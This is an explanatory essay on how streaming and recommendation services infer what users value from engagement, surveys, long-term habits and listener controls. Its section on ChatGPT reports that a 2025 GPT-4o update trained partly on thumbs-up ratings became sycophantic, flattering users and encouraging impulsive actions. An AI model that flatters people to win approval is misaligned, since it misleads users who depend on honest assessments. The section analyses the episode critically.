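Kleinberg and colleagues had social media in mind, and there is good evidence that people regret some of the time they spend on it. They cite experiments in which people who stopped using it were no less happy, and some were happier. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated in *Digital Addiction* that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

People seem to regret time spent on music less than time spent on social media. Moment, an app that tracks phone use, asked its users whether they were happy with the time they spent in other apps. Spotify was among the apps they were happiest with and Facebook was among those they were least happy with, according to results published by the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. The comparison is rough because people who install a tracking app may worry about their phone use more than most,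 and because Moment tracked screen time, whereas people often listen with the screen off.

In the model, the difference may arise because someone scrolling through posts usually can't do much else, while someone playing music can cook or drive at the same time. For the listener, W is only the value of silence or of something else she could listen to. If W is 0.1 instead of 1 and the other numbers stay the same, raising p from 0 to 0.8 adds four songs but lowers her utility only from 14 to 13.6. She would quit only if p exceeded about 0.993.

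But a low W also makes session length weaker evidence of value. A listener who barely cares about music, with a v of 0.15, would also play ten songs on average when p is 0, but her utility would be only 0.5. Engagement probably overstates how much listeners value music mainly because they have little reason to stop, rather than because they can't.

Some listening involves a conflict between two selves. A person may replay a new favourite until she is sick of it, when she would rather have kept it fresh, or put on songs with lyrics that distract her from her work. The model handles the second case better because it treats the value of each item as independent of what the user played before, so it can't represent a song that loses its appeal through repetition.

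### Comparing logs with listeners' own reports

One way to find out how engagement relates to value is to ask people about their listening and compare their answers with the logs. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021) summarises a study in which Spotify did this on its Home page. The researchers collected 200,000 judgements from 116,000 users about why they had come to the page and how satisfied they were. With the help of interviews, they identified eight intents, such as finding background music, getting quickly to saved music and exploring an artist in depth.

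They then tried to predict satisfaction from behaviour. A single model for all users did little better than guessing, even when its inputs included each person's intent. Separate models for each intent did much better, but there was little data to train the models for less common intents. The most successful approach related behaviour to satisfaction differently for each intent while sharing what it learned across intents, and was over 20% more accurate than the single model.

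The same action can be a good or bad sign, depending on what the listener wants. Scrolling suggests trouble if she wants music immediately, but not if she is enjoying browsing. Time spent on the page helped predict satisfaction among people looking for saved music, but not among those who wanted something in the background. Saves and downloads mattered more for people exploring an artist. *Search Mindsets* (Li, Thom and colleagues) found a similar pattern in Spotify searches, where clicks, streams and queries varied with the searcher's state of mind.

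Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2018) studied satisfaction with music discovery on Spotify, using interviews, surveys and logs. Some people wanted new music to play straight away, while others wanted a starting point for exploring. The researchers estimated satisfaction better when they accounted for a listener's goal, how far her behaviour departed from her usual habits, and how strongly she engaged with individual tracks. A listener who skips 29 of 30 recommended songs and saves the other might therefore be delighted, though an average over all 30 would make the recommendations look like a failure.

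The importance of intent is less clear outside music. *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke, 2023) repeated the Home page study on Videoland, a Dutch video service with about a million users, and obtained 2,632 complete responses. The basic model was 81% accurate in predicting whether people rated their satisfaction 4 or 5 out of 5, with or without information about intent. But it predicted that practically everyone was satisfied, and 81% of respondents were. Information about intent clearly helped only in identifying people who gave the lowest score. The survey also appeared after seven seconds on the home page, before most people could have watched anything, so it measured satisfaction with the page more than with the programmes.

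Both studies treat survey answers as the truth that behaviour should predict, but the response rate was only 3% on Videoland and 4.5% in the Spotify study. Bénédict and colleagues found that people who completed their survey bookmarked programmes about three times as often as users in general. They may have been unusually keen on bookmarks, or the survey may have reminded them of the feature.

*Familiarizing with Music*, a Deezer study, compared logs with what 4,070 users said about their general tastes rather than about a single session. The users rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that unfamiliar musical styles intrigued them. The researchers used playlists to sort songs into 128 clusters, which roughly correspond to genres. They took six months of each user's listening as a baseline and counted how many new clusters that user tried in the following week.

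People who strongly disagreed that unfamiliar styles intrigued them tried about 7 new clusters, and those who gave a rating of 4 tried about 8.5. Across all users, the correlation between this rating and the number of new clusters tried was only 0.06, so people's answers accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in how much they explored. The rating's correlation with the diversity of their listening was higher, at 0.19, but still weak.

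The gap may mean that people like to think of themselves as adventurous but mostly play what they know. In the two-selves model, the reflective self answers the survey and the impulsive self chooses the music. Measurement problems could also explain much of the gap. A single question and a single week are both noisy, and people can explore on the radio or at concerts. The researchers also left out any song a person played only once during the year, which removes many of the songs they tried and didn't return to. The study shows that stated and revealed preferences can differ widely, but it can't show which is closer to what people value.

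### What the same song means to different people

Interviews can uncover reasons that neither logs nor short surveys record. *Beyond User Needs* (2020) describes research for Spotify with 12 people in Boston, who kept diaries of moments when music stood out to them and then gave three-hour interviews at home. The researchers point out that much listening leaves people's hands and eyes free, so a service collects very little data about their experience after they press play.

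One study collected more than 400 examples of music that mattered to people, and sorted them by whether the person focused on the music or on their own life. Rodrigo, 25, loved the single repeated piano note that opens a Kanye West song. Yasmin, 32, loved Beyoncé's "Run the World" because it is about women running the world. Ken, also 32, constantly updated his beach volleyball playlist, which he valued because other players complimented him on it and it helped him make friends.

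Ken's log would show that he often plays and edits one playlist. A recommender could use that to find similar songs, but the log would not show that he cares about what the group enjoys. The study is too small to show how common such reasons are, and it deliberately included more people who lacked confidence in their musical taste. It does show that it is possible to predict correctly what someone will play while misunderstanding why they value it.

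### Value as a hidden variable

The earlier calculations about skips and saves used invented probabilities. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) proposes a way to estimate such probabilities from data. It treats value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if a person values an item and 0 if she doesn't. Each kind of engagement provides some evidence about V, and the aim is to calculate the probability that V is 1, given everything the person did.

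To connect behaviour with value, they choose one trusted signal, which they call an anchor. On Twitter, they used the "See less often" button and assumed that people almost never press it on tweets they value. A music service could use a dislike button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that listeners finish half of the songs they hear and skip the other half. They press "dislike" on 2% of the songs they finish and 8% of those they skip, or 5% overall. The calculation has three steps:

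1. Assume that listeners value half of all the songs they hear and never press "dislike" on those.
2. All the dislikes must then come from the other half, so people press "dislike" on 10% of the songs they don't value.
3. If that rate is the same for finished and skipped songs, 2%/10% = 20% of the finished songs and 8%/10% = 80% of the skipped songs are ones they don't value.

People therefore value 80% of the songs they finish and 20% of those they skip. These figures depend on the share of all songs that listeners are assumed to value. If that share is 80%, the figures become 92% and 68%, but finished songs are still more likely to be valued than skipped ones. Milli and colleagues assume that people value half of all items, and argue that the exact share matters little because they want to use the results for ranking.

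The assumption in step 3 is more important. An inattentive listener may let a song she doesn't value play to the end without pressing anything. Suppose people press "dislike" on only 2.5% of the unvalued songs they finish. Then the same observed dislike rate of 2% of finished songs would mean that 2%/2.5% = 80% of finished songs are ones they don't value, the opposite of the first result.

The full method can allow the chance of pressing the button to depend on other behaviour, but it then needs more information. Milli and colleagues compare recommendations the service made at random with those its algorithm chose. They assume that people value more of the algorithm's choices than of the random ones, and that a person who values an item behaves the same way whether it was chosen at random or by the algorithm. They describe this as a rough estimate. For example, if engineers had trained the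 algorithm to increase clicks, the method could count the extra clicks as extra value.

The method also requires that valuing an item affects a person's chance of pressing the button, and that pressing it doesn't cause the other behaviour in the model. The press must also be equally strong evidence whatever the person did beforehand. Skips might violate this last requirement if people sometimes press "dislike" only to stop hearing a favourite for a while.

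On Twitter, the method ranked retweets as stronger evidence of value than replies, and replies as stronger than clicks. This is plausible, since people sometimes reply in anger. Milli and colleagues evaluate the method by examining whether its results make sense. They don't use higher engagement as proof that it works, because they built it on the premise that engagement and value differ.

The designer still has to choose the anchor, and that choice helps determine what "value" means. If the anchor is a dislike button, any song the listener wouldn't want to reject has value, whereas far fewer songs would qualify if the anchor were repeated searches over several months. The method makes the designer state this judgement openly, but it can't show that the judgement is right.

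### Separating preferences from mistakes

Researchers in machine learning have a more general version of this problem. Some want computers to learn people's goals by observing what they do, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. Because people make mistakes, a common assumption is that they choose better options more often, but not always. For two songs with utilities u(A) and u(B), the rule is

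*P(A) = exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))]*

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If A is worth one unit more to her than B, she chooses at random when β is 0, plays A 73% of the time when β is 1, and plays A more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

An observer who sees her play A 73% of the time can work out only the product of β and the difference in utility. She may value the two songs very differently but choose between them fairly unreliably, or value them more similarly and choose more reliably. Mathematically, β could even be −1, in which case she would prefer B but still play A 73% of the time because she tends to choose the song she values less. Researchers assume that β is positive because the play data alone can't rule out a negative value.

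Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a broader result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe behaviour as the product of two things: what a person wants, and how she turns her wants into actions. Any pattern of behaviour fits many different combinations of the two. For example, a listener plays sad songs every night after a break-up:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
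|---|---|
| To hear sad songs | She picks what she wants |
| To feel better | She wrongly believes that sad songs will help |
| To avoid sad songs | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a habit |

All four explanations predict the same plays. More data would not help us choose between them, because each can include a rule for how she would act in every other situation. If she switched to cheerful songs in spring, for instance, an observer could attribute the switch to a change in either her wants or her beliefs.

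Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that a person wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. Another is that she wants nothing at all. A realistic account takes longer to state because it has to include moods, habits and false beliefs.

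People can still learn what others want, despite this result. Friends do it all the time, using a lot of shared knowledge about how people think and feel. Someone who hears about the break-up would immediately rule out the idea that the listener always picks what she wants least. But that shared knowledge has to come from somewhere other than her listening history. Asking her would also help, though because her answer is another piece of behaviour, the observer has to assume that she is honest and understands herself.

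Any estimate of value from engagement therefore depends on an assumption about which behaviour to trust. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and Milli and colleagues assume that an anchor is reliable. Such assumptions can be reasonable. For instance, someone who searched for a song every week for a year very likely wanted to hear it. But the data can't confirm these assumptions without further ones.

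### What happened when ChatGPT learned from thumbs

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, encountered a related problem with explicit feedback. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

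OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with a model update. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

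OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage. Some expert testers said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, and the company released it because of these positive signals. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

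A music service that trains on likes runs a similar risk, because people usually press "like" before they know whether they will still care about the song next month. However, the problems with the ChatGPT update can't be attributed to the thumbs data alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed.

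A thumbs-up is better evidence that a song is good than that a chatbot's advice is good. A listener who enjoys a song has already got most of what she wanted from it. A person who asks a chatbot whether her business plan is sound may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, but she needs to know whether that is true.

### Tastes in songs and moral values

To value something can mean to enjoy it, or to think it is important or right. Listening data are much better evidence of enjoyment than of what people think is important or right. If someone understands what she is hearing and enjoys it, there is usually no further question of whether she should. But if she thinks it is acceptable to cheat musicians out of their pay, others can ask for her reasons and argue that she is wrong.

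Suppose two people skip every song by a singer convicted of a violent crime. One dislikes his voice, and the other loves it but refuses to support him. Their logs could be identical, although only the second person is acting on a moral value. That value would also affect her behaviour elsewhere, such as whether she bought tickets to his concerts. She might change her mind if a court overturned the conviction, which would make no difference to the first listener.

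Engagement data can also miss values that a listener holds. A listener may believe that women deserve equal recognition in music but mostly play songs by men, because the service offers her those songs or she grew up with them. Her listening is some evidence that the belief doesn't guide her choice of music, but poor evidence that she doesn't hold it, since people often fail to live up to their values.

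In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the use of preferences to represent human values in AI, arguing that preferences leave out much of what values mean. Calling an act "cruel" or "generous" both describes and judges it, whereas a preference ranking shows only that a person would choose one outcome over another. People also form many preferences by thinking about their values in a particular situation, so a system that learned only the resulting choices might have no basis for deciding what to do when the situation changed.

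Another objection is that a single scale of utility may not fit values that people can't measure against each other. Suppose a woman can't decide whether a hymn from her father's funeral or the song from her first dance means more to her. If the two were equal, a slightly better recording of the hymn should make her prefer the hymn, but she may still be unable to choose. A recommender that gives every song a single score must treat one as better or the two as equal. This hardly matters for deciding what to play next, but it would matter more if a system had to choose between, say, a person's privacy and her safety.

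Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For a music service, these might include recommending songs honestly and treating musicians fairly. Listening data could help the service apply such standards, for example by showing which songs suit a listener, but the data can't determine what is fair.

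Actions often reveal moral commitments better than words do, which is a point in favour of behavioural data. A listener who gives up a favourite singer for years on principle shows more commitment than one who only criticises him. But an observer can recognise her sacrifice only by knowing that she loves his music and why she stopped playing it. The log can show that she used to play him often and then stopped, but not whether she stopped on principle or because she was bored.

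### The case for behavioural data

The main advantage of behavioural data is quantity. A survey sent to a million people produces 30,000 answers at a 3% response rate, while a streaming service logs the listening of every active user and continues to as their tastes change. A year of listening also covers many moods, so it is less affected than a survey answer may be by how a person felt on one day. Logs are therefore especially useful for comparing songs or noticing changes that surveys didn't cover, although more data won't correct systematic errors such as those from background music.

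Listening data are also free of some of the biases in surveys. The service doesn't have to word a question, people don't have to remember what they heard, and those who ignore surveys still appear in the log. Non-response can matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users are satisfied. If 5% of satisfied users answer a survey but only 2.5% of the others do, then

*(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.025) = 0.03 / 0.04 = 75%*

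The survey would therefore overstate satisfaction by 15 percentage points, and sending it to more people wouldn't correct this. Logs avoid this bias, but unequal exposure creates another.

Faking a listening history also takes an individual a long time. A person can claim to love opera by ticking a box, but logging 100 hours of opera takes 100 hours of playback. She could leave it playing with the sound off, but few people have any reason to deceive their own music app. Bots can easily fake plays in bulk, so this argument applies to ordinary listeners and not to the total number of plays a song receives.

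The argument is particularly strong for people who find it hard to describe what they like. *Beyond User Needs* calls them "lean back" listeners. They aren't confident about genres, struggle to remember songs and often rely on the radio or on friends. They might guess if asked to name their favourite kind of music, but their listening can show which songs they return to. But they are also the most likely to let someone else choose their music, so their logs depend heavily on what the service played them.

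## Attempts to measure value more directly

Companies have tried to measure what people value using more than whether they press play. Some check what people still use weeks later, and others ask people whether they are satisfied. Spotify has also begun to let listeners read and correct its description of their taste.

### Ranking by lasting habits

In 2023 Lucas Maystre and his colleagues at Spotify proposed ranking items by both the chance of a first play and the listening that follows it. According to *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), they hypothesized that recommendations satisfy people in the long run by helping them form habits with particular items, such as a podcast they follow or a playlist they use every day.

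For podcasts, the score is

*score = P(discovery) × E(active days)*

P(discovery) is the chance that a listener will play some of a show if the service puts it on her screen. E(active days) is the number of days she is then expected to play it over the next 60, counting the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she tries show A, which she would play on three days, and a 6% chance that she tries show B, which she would play on eight. Multiplying the two numbers gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.48, so the service puts B first even though she is less likely to try it. In repeated A/B tests, this approach led to more lasting listening and more use of the app, and Spotify adopted it in several places.

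The drawback is that the model can estimate a show's active days only from people who discovered it at least 60 days ago, so every newer show gets the same default value. Millions of people may try new shows during those two months, but the model can't yet use data on which ones they stay with.

### Updating the forecast day by day

Zhang and colleagues shorten the wait by using partial results. If a listener has played a show on six of the first ten days, her 60-day total will be at least six, and they can use the history of other shows to estimate how many more days she will play it.

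A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that listeners to past shows averaged 2 active days in the first ten and 3 in the full 60. After ten days with n listeners, the forecast for a new show's 60-day average is

*forecast = 3 + [0.4 / (0.25 + 4/n)] × (observed ten-day average − 2)*

The 0.4 is the covariance between the two averages, which measures how closely they rise and fall together from show to show. The 0.25 is the variance of the ten-day average between shows, and the 4 is the variance between listeners to the same show. If the 60-day averages of past shows have a standard deviation of 1, a new show with a ten-day average of 2.5 gets these forecasts:

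| Listeners observed | Forecast of active days | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 0.82 |
| 1,600 | 3.8 | 0.61 |

A good start from 16 people may be luck, so it moves the forecast only halfway. Even with unlimited listeners, the standard deviation would stay at 0.6, because some shows start well and then fade.

The actual method treats each of the 60 days as a separate measurement and updates the forecast daily. The researchers combine it with Thompson sampling to select shows. For each show, the algorithm draws a random value from the forecast's range of plausible outcomes, and it recommends the show with the highest draw. A new show's forecast is uncertain, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the algorithm to recommend it and collect data about it.

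The researchers also prove a limit on the algorithm's average regret, which is how far its choices fall short of the best available show. Apart from a small rounding term, early results multiply the limit by

*exp(−V)*

V measures how much the early results reduce uncertainty about a show's long-term average. If they don't reduce it at all, V is 0 and the limit doesn't change. In the example with 1,600 listeners, V is about 0.5, so the limit falls by roughly 40%.

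### The podcast experiments

Zhang and colleagues first ran simulations on records of real podcast listening from 2021 and 2022. They used 200 new shows to learn how listening usually develops and another 200 to test their forecasts. On average, people who discovered a show played it on about three of the 60 days.

An algorithm that rated shows by whether people came back the next day kept making poor choices however long it ran. One that used only complete results did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. One that used partial results did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that had all 60 days of results immediately. In a harder simulation, where one new show replaced the oldest every day, the algorithm using partial results had less than half the regret of either alternative.

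This success depended on what the algorithm had learned from earlier shows. Without that, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited. The method therefore assumes that new shows will follow the same patterns as earlier ones, and it could undervalue a series that starts slowly and wins a devoted audience in its second month.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users on a Home page shelf that recommended podcasts they hadn't heard. The control group's ranking used only completed 60-day results, while the test group's also used partial results. Both groups saw almost the same number of recommendations. For recently released shows, the new ranking raised discoveries per recommendation by nearly 30%, and it raised active days, return days and minutes over 60 days by more than 50%. Each discovery therefore led to roughly 15% more active days (1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15),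 and the rest of the gain in active days came from more people trying the shows.

For all shows together, active days per recommendation rose by 7% and minutes by more than 10%, although discoveries fell slightly. A company that judged the ranking only by first plays would have rejected it. But these figures cover only listening that began on the shelf, so they don't show how much people's total listening grew. Some of the extra podcast time may have replaced time spent on other podcasts or music.

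Spotify now uses the method for podcast recommendations across the service. It would need changes to work for songs. A podcast releases new episodes, which give people a reason to return, whereas interest in a song on Deezer peaked at around ten plays. A song that someone loves for a fortnight and then tires of would look like a failure after 60 days. Albums and playlists fit the idea of a lasting habit better than individual songs do.

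### Which behaviour predicts a return visit

Engineers can also avoid the wait by finding things people do during a visit that predict whether they will come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a study by researchers at Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving images. The study did not examine music, but a streaming service could run the same analysis on its logs.

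The researchers selected people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. They examined what these people did on a single day and whether they used the app on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% did.

Like play counts, counts of these actions depend on exposure, which here means how many images the app shows. Suppose a user normally clicks on five images in every 100. One day she sees 400 and clicks on 12. She has clicked more often than usual, but her rate has fallen from 5% to 3%. The researchers therefore divided each person's actions by the number of images shown, and subtracted her usual rate. Several relationships reversed:

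| Behaviour | Link to later use, judged against her past counts | Link after adjusting for images shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on images | Positive | Negative |
| Light interaction with many topics | Positive | Negative |
| Deep interaction with many topics | Positive | Positive |
| Saving images | Positive | Positive |
| Following one image to related ones | Positive | Positive |

A high click count mostly reflected how much someone had scrolled. Saves kept their positive link, which fits the earlier argument that a deliberate save is better evidence than a play. But even a model that combined all the behaviours scored only 0.65 to 0.70 on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.5. The links may also not be causal, since a person planning a new kitchen will save many images and return often, whatever the app recommends.

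A/B tests gave some evidence that acting on these signals helps. When the ranking also favoured images that led people to download or screenshot other images later in the visit, visits with a meaningful action rose by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues also penalised images that people opened and abandoned within a second. The average results improved at first, but occasional users later became less active. The researchers found that half a second was a better limit for these users, and with separate limits the trends were positive for both occasional and more frequent users. Streaming services may face the same problem, since a single time limit could lead them to misinterpret skips by some kinds of listener.

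### Whether returning shows value or habit

Whether a user returns to an app is better evidence of value than how long she stays. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self can prolong a session, but the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a user will return even if she expects to gain almost nothing, so her return shows only that the app seems slightly better than the alternatives.

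A listener may return to a streaming service for reasons other than the music, such as having her playlists there, sharing a family subscription, or having the app open by itself when she starts the car. A company can also increase return visits with notifications, without improving the music.

Counting active days also favours things that people use often over things that matter to them. Someone who half-listens to the headlines every morning can have 60 active days, while someone who finishes a six-part documentary in a weekend has two, even though they may remember it for years. A person who plays a requiem only on the anniversary of a death has one active day a year.

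Habits can still be evidence of value, because people often form them around things they have good reason to repeat. Maystre and colleagues' hypothesis depends on this. A service could test it by removing a show from the Home pages of a random group of the show's regular listeners. If most of them searched for the show, they wanted it, and if few did, they had probably been playing it because it was on their Home page.

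### Training a recommender on questionnaires

Platforms can measure value more directly by asking users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that learns partly from users' answers. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of some videos, but only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Users can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" with one tap, without interrupting the video.

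The company asks about roughly 0.5% of views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of its questions, which yields fewer than 100 answers per million views. If engineers simply added the answers to the rest of the training data, clicks and watch time would overwhelm them.

Li and colleagues therefore give the answers their own part of the network. The main part learns from behaviour, while a small add-on and a separate set of layers learn from the questionnaires. For a video with a satisfied answer and one with a dissatisfied answer, the questionnaire part has the loss

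*loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)*

Here s₁ is its score for the satisfying video, s₂ is its score for the other, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, so training to reduce the loss corrects the order.

Another training term passes this information to the main part, which produces the final ranking, by pushing it to favour the satisfying video more strongly than the questionnaire part does. The system learns continuously, so new answers can affect the ranking quickly.

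Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its service, on 5.1% of its main traffic:

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Forwarding videos | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

People watched slightly more and reported being slightly more satisfied. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the system would do if a change made people happier but led them to watch less. The company also measured satisfaction with the same question it had used to train the system, so the system could have learned to produce "satisfied" taps without improving anything else.

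Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire by comparing the answers with behaviour. Videos that people called satisfying had more engagement than average, and those they called dissatisfying had less. This suggests that people weren't answering at random. But researchers ask people because behaviour can mislead, and this agreement can't show which measure is right when the two differ.

The question also covers only one video at a time. The researchers chose it to capture the immediate experience rather than people's long-term interests or values. A person could be satisfied with each of 200 videos and still regret spending the evening on them.

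### Who answers

A service can correct for uneven response rates if it knows how likely different groups are to respond, much as it can correct for unequal exposure. Suppose it puts a question to 5,000 frequent users and 5,000 occasional ones:

| Group | Truly satisfied | Response rate | Answers | Satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 80% | 4% | 200 | 160 |
| Occasional users | 60% | 1% | 50 | 30 |

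The true satisfaction rate is 70%, but 190 of the 250 answers, or 76%, are "satisfied". Dividing each group's satisfied answers by its response rate gives the correct total, 160/0.04 + 30/0.01 = 7,000 satisfied users out of 10,000.

The correction works here because, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to respond. If annoyed people close the app without answering, weighting by group won't recover their opinions. Kuaishou's seven-second rule also leaves out people who quit a long video after three seconds, because they never see the question. They are probably among the least satisfied.

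The nearest equivalents in music are Spotify's Home page survey, Pandora's thumbs and Piki's paid ratings. An on-screen question would work less well for music than for video, because many people listen with their phone in a pocket. Most of those who saw it would already be looking at the app, perhaps to skip the song. Asking later would reach more listeners, but some wouldn't remember what had played.

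### Controls over the listening record

Listeners can also tell a service how to interpret their behaviour. Since 2023, Spotify users have been able to exclude a playlist from their taste profile, the company's interpretation of what they like. Spotify later extended this to individual tracks, for free and paying users worldwide. The company suggests using the tool for sleep sounds, a child's favourite song or a one-off listen.

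An exclusion covers past plays as well as future ones. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) gives the example of someone who has played white noise every night for a year. Suppose she has 3,600 plays each of white noise and music, all weighted equally. If the service ignored only new plays of white noise and she kept playing 300 songs a month, white noise would still make up 40% of her record after six months. If it also ignored the old plays, the share would fall to zero at once. According to Spotify's help page *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*, excluded plays have "less impact" on recommendations, and excluded sleep music doesn't affect Discover Weekly (a personalised playlist) or Wrapped (a summary of the user's listening).

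In September 2026, Spotify added an option to exclude all children's and family music. Christoffel (2026) writes in *Spotify’s newest feature has been on my Apple Music wishlist for years* that every parent has probably asked for it.

These tools supply information that a log lacks. A parent who taps "exclude" on a much-played nursery song probably doesn't play it for her own pleasure. By excluding it, she tells the service that the song is a poor guide to what else she wants, without having to say that she dislikes it.

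A newer feature, also called Taste Profile, lets people describe their taste in words. Spotify tested it in New Zealand and began offering it to US Premium subscribers aged 18 and over on 23 September 2026, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026). Users read a short summary of their interests in music, podcasts and audiobooks. They can then type a correction, such as a request for more contemporary jazz or music for an early run, and edit or delete it later. Changes to the Home page typically appear within a few hours.

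A note guides the recommendations but doesn't override them. According to Spotify's *Taste Profile* help page, users can't set rules such as "always show" or "never show", so a listener can't rely on a note to keep a particular singer off their Home page.

Spotify reports that more than 80% of its listeners name personalisation as what they love most about it, but its announcements of these controls include no figures for how many people use them. The share is probably small, because people rarely press "like", which takes one tap, and writing a note takes more effort. Those who do write one may be unusually interested in music or unusually unhappy with their recommendations.

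Designers have little research to help them combine such requests with behaviour. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a personalised newsletter of Associated Press articles. Its readers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. The team found no research papers on news recommendation that used readers' declared interests in this way, and no good evidence on the best way to ask for them.

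Higley and colleagues built one ranking from clicks and another from stated interests, then merged the two. For the second, they score interest and disinterest separately and subtract disinterest from interest, because a single embedding represents both poorly. This weakness may help explain why Spotify's written profiles had trouble with requests for less of something. They still don't know how much weight to give each ranking, because the usual accuracy tests measure whether a system predicts clicks, not whether it follows a request. They mostly judge the results by reading the newsletters themselves.

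### When wishes and behaviour differ

The main objection to relying on stated wishes is that they can be aspirational. A listener may ask for contemporary jazz because she would like to be someone who enjoys it, then skip nearly every jazz song the service plays. A recommender that followed her request would perform worse, as measured by skips, than one that ignored it.

In reply, one can say that the gap between her wish and her behaviour is itself informative. Without the note, the log would show only that she skips jazz, and a recommender would stop offering it. With the note, the service knows that something needs explaining:

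| Possible explanation | What the service could try |
|---|---|
| It chose the wrong jazz | Offer different styles |
| She wants jazz only at certain times | Offer it in the evening instead of at the gym |
| She needs several hearings to enjoy it | Repeat a few songs over some weeks |
| She likes the idea of jazz more than the music | Ask whether she still wants it |

Some of these explanations would support the note. A person learning to enjoy jazz may skip a lot of it at first. If she still wants to continue, her wish is better evidence of what she values than her early skips are. But if she skips every style of jazz at every hour for months and never asks for it again, the service should probably give the skips more weight.

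People can also state wishes that their listening history could not reveal. Hypebot points out that a listener can now express curiosity about a genre before she has played any of it. She has no history in that genre for the wish to contradict, and stating it may get her music that a recommender trained on her past would never have offered.

### Comparing the three approaches

All three approaches can be manipulated to some extent. Bots can return to a song every day for 60 days, although this takes more effort than playing it once, and a podcast maker can gain active days by splitting one long episode into five short ones. Fake accounts can answer questionnaires, but the service chooses which items to ask about. A false note in Taste Profile mainly affects the account it came from, unless engineers also use the notes to train recommendations for other people.

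| | Long-term outcomes | Questionnaires | Listener controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 60 days for the full result, with useful forecasts after about ten | Seconds, but enough answers take longer to collect | Hours at most, once the listener acts |
| Cost | No effort for listeners; the service needs long records of similar items | A small interruption for everyone asked | The listener has to notice a problem and correct it |
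| Coverage | Everyone whose use the service logs | Fewer than one in 10,000 views on Kuaishou | Exclusions are open to all Spotify users, and written notes to adult Premium users in the US and New Zealand |
| Openness to manipulation | Moderate: bots, notifications and frequent releases can all raise the count | Moderate: fake accounts can answer, and a company can choose when to ask | Low, if notes affect only the writer's own recommendations |
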